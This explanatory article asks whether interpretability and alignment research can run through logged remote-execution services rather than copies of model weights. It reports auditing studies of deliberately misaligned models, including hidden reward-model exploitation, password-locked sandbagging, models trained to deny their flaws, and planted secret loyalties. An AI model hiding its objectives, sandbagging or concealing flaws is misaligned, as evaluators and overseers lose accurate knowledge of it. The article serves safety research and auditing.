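# Can alignment and interpretability research be done through logged interfaces instead of copies of model weights?

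## What does it mean to study a model without holding its weights?

Alignment researchers try to get AI models to use their abilities as people intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs. Much of the work in both fields consists of reading or changing the numbers inside a model, and researchers have usually done this by loading a copy on a machine they control. They may record what they do in a paper or a notebook, or not at all.

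Researchers can also study a model that stays on a server run by someone else. They send their experiments to the server, which runs them, returns the results and logs each request. How much research could move to such a server depends on what the research does to a model, which is easiest to see with a very small example.

### A model completes a sentence

A language model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" should continue with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences like this one to study mainly GPT-2 XL, an openly released model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

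**Weights** are the learned numbers that make up a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. After that they stay fixed, so a model with 1.5 billion weights uses the same numbers for text about the Space Needle and for a cake recipe. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model and alter it.

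**Activations** are the intermediate numbers a model computes while turning an input into an output. The model splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to transform the lists. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

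Meng and colleagues used activations to find where in the model the answer "Seattle" comes from. They ran the model three times. On the first run they saved every activation. On the second they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which obscured the subject and would probably make the model give a wrong city. On the third they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and checked whether the correct answer recovered. Over about a thousand factual statements, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of the model's recall of such facts therefore seems to pass through a small part of the network.

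A **gradient** measures how sensitive a model's output is to a small change in a weight or activation. If a researcher raises one weight by a tiny amount *d*, the probability of "Seattle" changes by roughly *g* × *d*, where *g* is the gradient for that weight. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the weights and activations. Training repeatedly computes the gradients and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the model's error. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) points out that a researcher may also want to look at the gradients without updating the weights, which is a separate kind of access from the ability to train.

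Now suppose the researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. A false fact makes a good test because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. One way is **fine-tuning**, which means further training of an already trained model, in this case on text that places the Space Needle in Paris. The other is a **weight edit**, a direct change to chosen weights without ordinary training. Meng and colleagues treated one block of weights *W* in a middle layer as a look-up table. They computed a key *k* that stands for "Space Needle" and searched for a value *v* that makes the model produce "Paris". Then they replaced *W* with a new block *W′* such that *W′k* = *v*, choosing the *W′* that changed the table's other entries least.

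On a standard test of 10,000 statements, the edit produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer and 22.2% for the unmodified model. The two methods were about equally effective by that measure, but they leave different traces. Fine-tuning uses a training set that someone could inspect later, while an edit of this kind can consist of one short calculation.

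Researchers have moved from studying facts about landmarks in an old model to doing the same kind of work on commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found internal features (patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) that stood for Texas. When they suppressed these and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The work required access to the model's internals, which the team had because it was part of Anthropic.

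### A copy, or a connection to a server

If the researcher in the three-run experiment holds the weights, she can run the sentence three times on her own machine, with a few lines of code that save and overwrite activations, and nobody else has to know. She could also fine-tune the model to do something quite different or give the file to a friend, and the owner could not take it back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the same point about information in general, that whoever shares it cannot later revoke it and has no guarantee that the recipients will keep it to themselves.

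In **remote execution**, a researcher sends instructions to a server that holds the model's weights. She writes the same instructions she would use with her own copy, such as running a sentence, saving some of the model's internal numbers, adding noise, and restoring one of the saved numbers. The server runs them and returns the probabilities she asked for. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing service that does this for openly released models. Shevlane had suggested something similar for private models, where an outside researcher uploads an analysis tool and the developer runs it and sends back the results.

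A **logged interface** also records who sent each request, when, to which model, and what the request did. Hosting a model makes it possible to log every request, but someone still has to turn the logging on, keep the logs, and protect them from the people whose actions they describe.

A **raw weight copy** is a copy of a model's weights that a researcher can use outside any recording system, so a file's physical location is a poor guide to whether it qualifies. A file on a university computer usually does. So does a file on a company's own cluster, if an employee can load it and experiment without being recorded.

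The general name for the server arrangement is **structured access**. Shevlane defines it as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", by technical and often bureaucratic means. He says the control should prevent the user from doing harm with the system and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved customers use through an online interface while it kept the weights. The idea rests on a distinction between a model as information, which people can inspect and copy, and a model as a tool, which they can use without having a copy.

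This idea conflicts somewhat with the research described above. Shevlane's controls exist partly to stop users from modifying the model, and a researcher who edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris is modifying it. He recognised this problem and proposed that developers let researchers make authorised modifications and run interpretability tests remotely, but he left open how deep those tests could go before they revealed too much about how to rebuild the model.

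### Grades of access

Researchers usually describe access with three words borrowed from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the definitions that most later work follows. Applied to the running example, they come out like this:

| Grade | What a researcher can do with the Space Needle sentence |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the sentence, read "Seattle", try other wordings |
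| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of "Seattle" against "Portland", or certain activations |
| White-box | Read and change any activation, compute gradients, fine-tune the model, edit its weights |

"Grey-box" covers a wide range of access, and two services that both claim the label may have little in common. The ambiguity in "white-box" matters more here, because the term combines being able to do anything to a model with being able to take a copy of it. Casper and colleagues therefore add a category, "de facto white-box" access, in which a researcher can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of auditing techniques, this category permits everything else that full white-box access permits, from gradient-based attacks to fine-tuning.

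If that comparison is right, a researcher could in principle do white-box work through a server. But such a service may not exist for the most capable models, and working through one may be slower or less flexible than working on a copy.

### Two groups with opposite problems

Outside researchers generally have less access than they want. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers published from 2020 to early 2023. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied only models that the firm had built itself. Only one of the 18 academic papers studied just its authors' own models, and the others used openly released models, commercial interfaces or a mixture. Seven of the twelve researchers they interviewed, all academics, said that access determined which projects they took on, and some had dropped projects because they lacked it.

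Those figures are more than three years old, and the open models have improved a great deal since, but the complaint persists. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often give even the evaluators they invite only black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to do the work.

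A major reason companies hold back is to protect trade secrets. In October 2026, Reuters cited people familiar with talks between laboratories and evaluators, who said the companies feared that assessors working on their premises would carry proprietary information to rivals. The Indian Express ran the report as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

Some company staff, by contrast, need the weights to train, test and run the model. An engineer who starts a training job on the company's cluster, or loads the weights into her own program, may never pass through the customer interface, with its controls and logs. The company may or may not record what she does by other means. This possibility follows from how such work is organised, and is not evidence that any particular company has a gap. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*,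 observed that research on access had concentrated on the public and neglected internal actors.

**Complete logging** means recording every use and every modification of a model, including those by the research team, with no exempt route. A detailed log of millions of customer requests is incomplete if it leaves out the research team.

An **embedded evaluator** is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of staff. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The model's architecture stayed off limits. Because embedded evaluators have much of the access that staff have, anyone writing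 a rule about logging staff has to decide how it applies to them.

Safety researchers worry that a model's outputs alone may not be enough to study it. Nobody can try every input, and Casper and colleagues argue that tests of inputs and outputs are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour. Researchers also learn by building **model organisms**, models to which they deliberately give a known flaw so that they or others can study it or try to detect it. Building one requires changing a model, often in ways that sound alarming when described.

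The opposing concern is that the few people with the deepest access could misuse it. Companies keep **helpful-only models**, versions trained to comply even with harmful requests, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use one for a cyberattack, and an employee could do the same. Someone able to fine-tune a model might also give it a **secret loyalty**, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Research access that leaves no record could help a small group seeking power do such things. A researcher building a model organism with a planted loyalty and a conspirator planting a real one could run much the same training code. To tell them apart, an investigator would want to know who ran it, on which model, and where the result went.

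## What access do alignment and interpretability researchers need?

Bucknall and Trager tried to count what safety researchers do to models by recording every kind of access used in each of 66 papers. They first listed the things anyone can do to a language model and sorted them into five groups.

Sampling means sending prompts and reading replies. It can also include seeing the probability of each possible next token, or changing how a token is picked from those probabilities. Fine-tuning includes ordinary training on examples, training with a custom loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its outputs. Inspecting means reading weights, activations and gradients, and running calculations on them. Modifying means overwriting weights or activations, for instance in the middle of a run. The last group, which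 Bucknall and Trager call "meta", covers the model's training data, snapshots saved partway through training, related models of other sizes, and facts such as how big the model is and how its makers trained it.

They also sorted the papers by field and by where the models came from. An API is a programming interface that lets a user's code send requests to a hosted model.

| Field | Papers | Own organisation's models | API only | Open models | A mixture |
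|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Almost 75% of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Interpretability papers were the most likely to read or change a model's internals, and they worked on activations slightly more often than on any other part. Evaluation papers, which measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave, mostly needed only prompts and replies.

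These counts show what researchers did, which differs somewhat from what they needed. Commercial APIs didn't offer activations or gradients, so researchers could hardly have written an interpretability paper using only those APIs. The sample also leans towards researchers who had access to weights, because Bucknall and Trager began with the publications of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. They then added papers that cited those publications.

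In Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews, eight researchers complained about missing information. They often couldn't tell which model an API was serving, or whether its developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. One author attributed a model's odd behaviour to RLHF and learned after publication that the model had never been trained with it. A line of documentation would have prevented that mistake, while deeper access to the model's internals might not have.

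The interviewees agreed that interpretability needed the deepest access. One said it took "full code access to the model in some complicated way", which an API might provide one day but didn't yet. They disagreed about whether researchers need to see the model's internal values. One thought that causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' three-run method, could map a model without showing anyone its activations. Another expected any such service to reveal the number and size of the model's parts.

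Bucknall and Trager collected the papers in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, and one interviewee said then that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. They left reading and changing internals out of the research API they recommended, partly because the methods were immature and partly because the internals were sensitive. The methods have matured since, as the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows, but the internals are no less sensitive, which is why the disagreement about seeing the numbers matters.

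### Seeing the numbers, or having them computed

Bucknall and Trager remark, almost in passing, that a researcher may be able to train a probe on activations she never sees. A **probe** is a small classifier that tries to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. The server runs the model on a thousand labelled statements and takes the list of activations *a* from one layer each time. The probe computes

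*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *w* is a list with one number for each activation, *b* is a single number, and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* sits close to the labels. All of this can happen on the server, which then returns the probe's accuracy on statements it hasn't met. If the server also returns *w*, the researcher learns how many activations the layer has, since the two lists are the same length. That is a small instance of the leak the more pessimistic interviewee had in mind.

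A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that redescribes activations in terms people can read. It turns *a* into a longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *â* from *f*. Training minimises

|*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ|*f*|,

so it rewards an accurate rebuild and charges for every active feature, with λ setting the price. Features that survive the charge often stand for something recognisable. The researcher finds out what by looking at the texts on which a feature is active, and for that she needs feature scores and the texts, not the activations. Training takes a very large number of activations, which is a reason to do it on the machine that holds the model instead of sending them all to hers.

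Researchers need to see even less when they change activations. Meng and colleagues' third run was an example of activation patching, for which the server only needs to report how much the probability of "Seattle" changed. Ablation, a cruder method, sets part of the model to zero or to its average value. Bucknall and Trager point out that an ablation can be informative even if the researcher doesn't know the values she replaced.

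Gradient attribution estimates which parts of the input mattered to the answer. The researcher picks a result, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Seattle" and "Portland", and the server runs one backward pass from it. One common version scores each word by multiplying each number *x* that represents the word by its gradient *g* and adding up the products, Σ*xg*. "Space Needle" should score higher than "located". The researcher needs to be able to choose the result and see those few scores.

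**Steering** adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a model more inclined to be honest by running pairs of honest and dishonest responses through it, taking the difference in activations at the last token in layer 40, and adding that difference at every token of later runs. The server can compute, store and apply this difference, and the researcher reads the steered replies.

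Building model organisms requires training. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with planted flaws, which Sheshadri and colleagues made mainly for other people to practise auditing. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and kept its 70 billion weights frozen while training an adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. They trained some adapters on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the flaw, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained a second adapter to keep each model from admitting its flaw, and combined the two. Researchers can do all of this without seeing the weights, but someone has to store the altered models and let auditors query them. To write the conversations, the researchers prompted a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet, and companies have the most reason to log the use of that kind of model.

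Given a pair of sentences, a server could make a weight edit like the one that changed a model's output about the Space Needle's location. That would serve people who use existing editing methods, but those who invent new ones would need to send the server their own code.

Studies of training from scratch are an exception. Bucknall and Trager say that an API to finished models does not help research on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. To test whether filtering that text makes a model safer, a researcher has to train a model on the filtered text. She needs computing power, data and training code, and she produces her own weights.

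| Method | What has to happen to a model | What the researcher has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read activations on labelled inputs, train a classifier on them | The classifier's accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder | Read a great many activations, train and run a second network | Which features are active on which text |
| Activation patching | Save activations from one run, write them into another | The change in the output |
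| Gradient attribution | Run a backward pass from a result the researcher picks | One score per word or component |
| Steering | Read activations on contrasting prompts, add the difference to later runs | The steered replies |
| Model organism | Fine-tune, keep the altered model, let others query it | The altered model's behaviour |
| Weight edit | Compute on activations, gradients and weights, then overwrite some weights | The edited model's behaviour |
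| Training from scratch | Choose the data and method, run the whole training, save snapshots | How the snapshots behave, and often their internals |

Nothing in the last column strictly requires raw activations or weights, so in principle most of this work can stay on a server. But the table covers only existing methods. When a probe fails, researchers usually plot the activations, and people invent methods by noticing something strange in the plots. An interface that returned only finished scores would work for researchers applying existing techniques but frustrate those developing new ones. Returning raw activations on request would help them a good deal, but it would also let more information leak through the interface.

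### Does deeper access change what researchers find?

Part of the case for deeper access rests on principle, and Casper and colleagues argue it most fully. An auditor with gradients can search for inputs that break a model instead of guessing at them, and an auditor who can fine-tune can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documentation, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests, which they call outside-the-box access. Charnock and colleagues add that shallow access can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability, or to overstate one because they couldn't rerun a doubtful test.

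People would most like to settle this question with an auditing game from March 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's replies during training, and to keep quiet about doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

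The losing team lacked both internal access and training data, so its loss doesn't show that internal access alone made the difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) emphasizes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Comparing a team that had only internal access with one that had only the data would help separate the two effects.

Anthropic has since filled in the first of those, using AI agents instead of people. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. The model's hidden motivation showed in dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate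 into every recipe (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). This is decent evidence that activations can substitute for training data, though it comes from the tool's makers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested such tools on several auditing tasks, including catching a model in a silent fabrication. Scores on every task improved early in the tool's training, but further training lowered some of them. They also had to work on reducing false claims in the descriptions.

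Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, varied one team's access to models. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on activations. It classified only one model correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one sandbagger. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

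The improvement from one to two means little, since the same people had already spent weeks on the same models. The study's much stronger result is that training on a single correct worked answer brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had been there. Removal is enough for an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do, and it requires fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues built their sandbagging models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and they warn that these models may be easier to restore than one that sandbags for reasons of its own.

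The larger comparisons of 2026 are less favorable to internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one extra tool at a time and counted how often it worked out a model's planted flaw. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't use the model's internals. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued each one as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Prefilling, where the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues, reached 51.6% with the same kind of help from a helper model.

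Tools that used model internals helped on some models but not others. On models that had learned their flaw from invented documents and had only light training against confessing, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and where the training against confessing was tougher, the investigator scored about 3.5 points lower than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did worst, at 22.3% overall, because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, which misled the investigator. On a model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8, but prefilling with the helper model succeeded in 15.

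The investigator agent was part of the problem. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed that lead. The tools that performed best are black-box in that they don't read activations, but they still need a service that lets the researcher write part of the model's reply or drop the conversation format altogether, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

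Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, went after a subtler problem. If a model will explain itself when asked properly, a tool that reads its internals may look useful only because nobody asked. They state the point as a bound. Let *D* be some questions with the model's answers, *V* the reasons the model gives, *W* the output of an internal tool, and *Y* the model's answer to a new question *X*. The best possible accuracy in predicting *Y* with the tool exceeds the best possible without it by at most

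√(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* measures how much *W* still reveals about *Y* to someone who already has everything else. If it reveals nothing more, the gain is zero. If it reveals 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), the gain can be no more than 5 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some copies explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were truthful, no internal tool beat asking the model. When they were missing or false, gradient attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think this is because gradients follow what drives the decision, while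 the other tools' readings mostly reflect what the input is about. The gain is modest, but it appears in the case that safety researchers worry about most, where the model's own account can't be trusted.

Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied quirks that arose naturally. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues showed an AI predictor many cases like this and asked whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They offered it sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three led to better predictions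 than reading the transcript. A weak predictor is unlikely to explain this, since the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8 and the result held with models from two other companies. The tools' output included the relevant concepts but almost never a claim that one thing had caused another.

The predictor was not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting it. This limits what the result shows about access. It counts against reading activations as a shortcut to finding causes, but patching and steering were not tested. In each case, the experiment that revealed the cause was to edit a prompt and sample 30 replies, which needs only an ordinary API.

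How researchers build their test models also affects the results of all the games with planted flaws. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), internal tools consistently beat a baseline that saw only inputs and outputs. But one way of training a model to keep a secret word had skewed its activations towards the word, which made the tools look unrealistically good. When asked directly, the models could also refuse without representing the secret internally, so the tools had nothing to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how easily auditors can read it, but it did not establish a causal link.

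This evidence supports fine-tuning as an evaluation tool more clearly than it supports reading activations, with gradients somewhere in between. But the tests all measure whether internals help someone predict or catch bad behaviour. A researcher who wants to know how a model computes an answer would have to look inside it even if prompting caught every planted flaw in an auditing game.

### Open weights and large models

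Many interpretability researchers kept studying weak models after much stronger open models came out, so access to weights is not their only obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers. For each, they looked up the largest open model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Only a small group studied models that scored 70% or more.

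Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering accounts for part of the gap. A laboratory with high-end graphics processors can study a model of up to about 70 billion weights. A model with 530 billion needs around a terabyte of processor memory just to run, spread over several machines, and researchers have to fit their experiments into the code that splits the model across those machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, and they have a stake in it because they run a service meant to remove that burden.

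Convenience must explain some of it too. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma 2 2B, with about two billion weights, because it was quick to experiment on and other people had already built interpretability tools for it. Even in the study of natural quirks, Karvonen and colleagues ran their main tests of the activation-reading tools on models with 8 and 27 billion weights, though they ran prompt experiments on models as large as Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion.

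## Can researchers read and change activations on someone else's server?

Researchers can do this from a laptop if the model is openly released. The **National Deep Inference Fabric** (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded on its graphics processors and runs other people's experiments on them. Northeastern University developed NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois and funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write their experiments with **NNsight**, a free extension of PyTorch, the Python library most of them already use to build and run neural networks.

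Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built both, noticed that in nearly all work on a model's internals, researchers insert their own code between the steps of code that someone else wrote to run the model. With a small model, this affects only how tidy the code is. With a model spread over many processors, it also means that nobody outside the researchers' laboratory can repeat the experiment without rebuilding the same set-up. The group instead writes each experiment as a separate object, which a server can run inside a model it already has in memory.

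### Three neurons in layer 16

Their worked example uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. In each layer of this model, one component expands every token's list of numbers into a much longer list, whose entries researchers call neurons, and then squeezes it back to the usual length. Llama's code calls the squeezing step `down_proj`, so the numbers that enter `down_proj` are the current values of the neurons. The experiment gives the model the words "The truth is the", sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to 10 at the last word, and looks at what the model writes next. With the variables renamed, the code is short:

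```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

llama = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
squeeze = llama.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with llama.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    squeeze.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = llama.output.save()

scores = result["logits"][0, -1]
print(llama.tokenizer.decode(scores.argmax()))
```

The `LanguageModel` line fetches a "meta" version of the model, which has the shape and number type of every component but placeholders instead of weights. The indented lines describe a change and a reading, but Python doesn't run them on a model as it reaches them. The `-1` selects the last token. When the block ends, NNsight sends the experiment to NDIF because `remote=True` is set. If the researcher deletes that setting, NNsight loads the weights and runs the same experiment on her own machine.

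The change reverses the completion's meaning, for example from "truth" to "lie". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the example to show how the software works. A single prompt is weak evidence about what the three neurons do in general.

Without NNsight, the researcher would use a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever the model reaches a chosen component. She would write the function, attach it, run the model and detach it, which takes six lines of code instead of NNsight's three. The more important difference is that a hook exists in the memory of the machine that holds the weights, while NNsight can send the experiment to another machine.

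### What travels to the server

When the block closes, NNsight converts it into an **intervention graph**, a list of operations with links showing which result feeds which. In simplified form, the graph for the three neurons has five parts:

| Operation | Link to the model |
|---|---|
| Take the values entering `down_proj` in layer 16 | Getter |
| Set three of them to 10 at the last token | None |
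| Pass the altered values on to `down_proj` | Setter |
| Take the model's final output | Getter |
| Keep that output after the run ends | None |

A **getter** carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a **setter** carries a value from the experiment back into the model. NNsight writes the graph as text in a format based on JSON and sends it to NDIF with the prompt and the name of the model. The text contains no weights or activations. A researcher can save it, track its versions and send it again later, and a server could keep it as an exact record of her request.

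At NDIF, a front-end server puts the request in a queue and passes it to the machines that hold the chosen model. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, is split into shards on several processors. The first shard passes the whole graph to the others, and none starts until all of them have it.

The server then runs the model on the prompt and carries out each part of the graph when the model reaches the relevant component, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call interleaving. If an experiment uses a value that is split across several processors, the server gathers the pieces, applies the researcher's operation to the whole value and splits the result up again. The researcher can therefore write code as if the model were on one machine.

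During the run, the server deletes each intermediate value once no remaining operation uses it. The `.save()` command adds an operation that prevents this deletion. When the run finishes, the first shard puts the saved values in a store, the researcher's computer receives a message that they are ready, and NNsight downloads them and fills in the variable `result`.

In this example she gets back more than she needs. The server returns a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary at each of five positions in the prompt (four words and a start marker), or about 640,000 numbers. Her own computer then picks the highest score at the last position. If she had moved the `argmax()` into the block and saved only its result, the server would have returned one number. So the person who writes the experiment decides how much leaves the server, which is harmless for an open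 model but a serious concern for a secret one.

### Why the graph may not contain a loop

A server can run an experiment only if it can order the operations so that each one has its inputs before it runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the model and the experiment as graphs of values and operations. A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment to an operation in the model. Their rule forbids any path through the model from the operation a setter feeds to the value a getter reads, and any path through the experiment from the setter's value to the operation the getter feeds. Either path could create a loop, in which a calculation would have to wait for its own result.

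A researcher can't write the output of layer 20 into layer 10 during the same run, because layer 10 has to finish before layer 20 can start. She can instead use two runs, saving the output of layer 20 in the first and writing it into layer 10 in the second. NNsight lets her bundle both runs into a session, which goes to the server as one request and keeps the saved value there between runs.

If the rule applied literally to a whole request, it would forbid most useful experiments. For example, the three-neuron request changes layer 16 and then reads the final output, which lies further along the same path. This is harmless because the change isn't calculated from that output. The rule therefore makes sense only for getters and setters in the same edit, which fits how Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define a single intervention.

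### Sharing one running model

On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher gets whole machines and loads her own copy of the model, and the processors sit idle while she thinks. NDIF instead runs one copy of each model for everyone to share. This saves money, but if one person's change to layer 16 stayed in place, it would spoil the next person's results.

NDIF avoids this by adding each experiment to the calculation only while that experiment runs, and by having users work on a copy of the model's weights instead of the shared originals. It also relies on Hugging Face, where most researchers download open models, to check permissions. A request requires the "meta" version of the model, which Hugging Face gives only to people the model's owner has approved.

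By 2021, Anthropic had built Garçon, an internal tool that let its researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster by running arbitrary code there. This was very flexible, but two people can't safely run arbitrary code in the same copy of a model, so every user needed a separate copy. Strangers can share one model on NDIF in large part because its intervention graphs consist of operations that the server recognises.

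Sharing a server slowed responses in the 2024 design, because requests ran one after another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B at once, each sending a prompt of up to 24 words and asking for the output of a randomly chosen layer. The median response time grew roughly linearly with the number of users and became less predictable. They planned to combine several people's requests into a single run of the model, which would shorten the queue.

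### How fast is it?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences in which the model must work out which of two people the sentence refers to, repeating each measurement 128 times. In one setting, the researcher loads the model and runs everything on a cluster machine with four high-end graphics processors. In the other, the researcher sends the same experiment to NDIF, which runs it on the same kind of hardware. The times below are in seconds.

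| Model | Start-up, cluster | Start-up, NDIF | One patching run, cluster | One patching run, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves time only at start-up, because it has already loaded the model. Each patching run took between 0.3 and 0.85 seconds longer through NDIF at every model size, because the request and the results have to cross a network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution improves the running time for models of 3 billion weights and more, but their figures support this only if the running time includes loading the model.

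NDIF is therefore faster overall for a researcher who does only a few runs, but slower for one who does many. On these figures, a researcher with her own cluster machine would save time by using it after 9 patching runs on the 8-billion-parameter model and after 114 on the 70-billion one. The second number is rough, since the same calculation for the OPT model of nearly the same size gives 28. The figures also leave out time spent queuing, whether for NDIF or for a cluster machine. Many researchers have no cluster machine, so their choice is between waiting an extra half second and not doing the experiment.

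She can also reduce network delay by grouping her runs in a session. Suppose she repeats Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, the three-run method from the Space Needle example, on a model with 48 layers and a sentence of 10 tokens. Restoring one activation at a time takes 480 runs. If each run has half a second of network delay, sending them separately adds four minutes, while sending them in one session adds about half a second.

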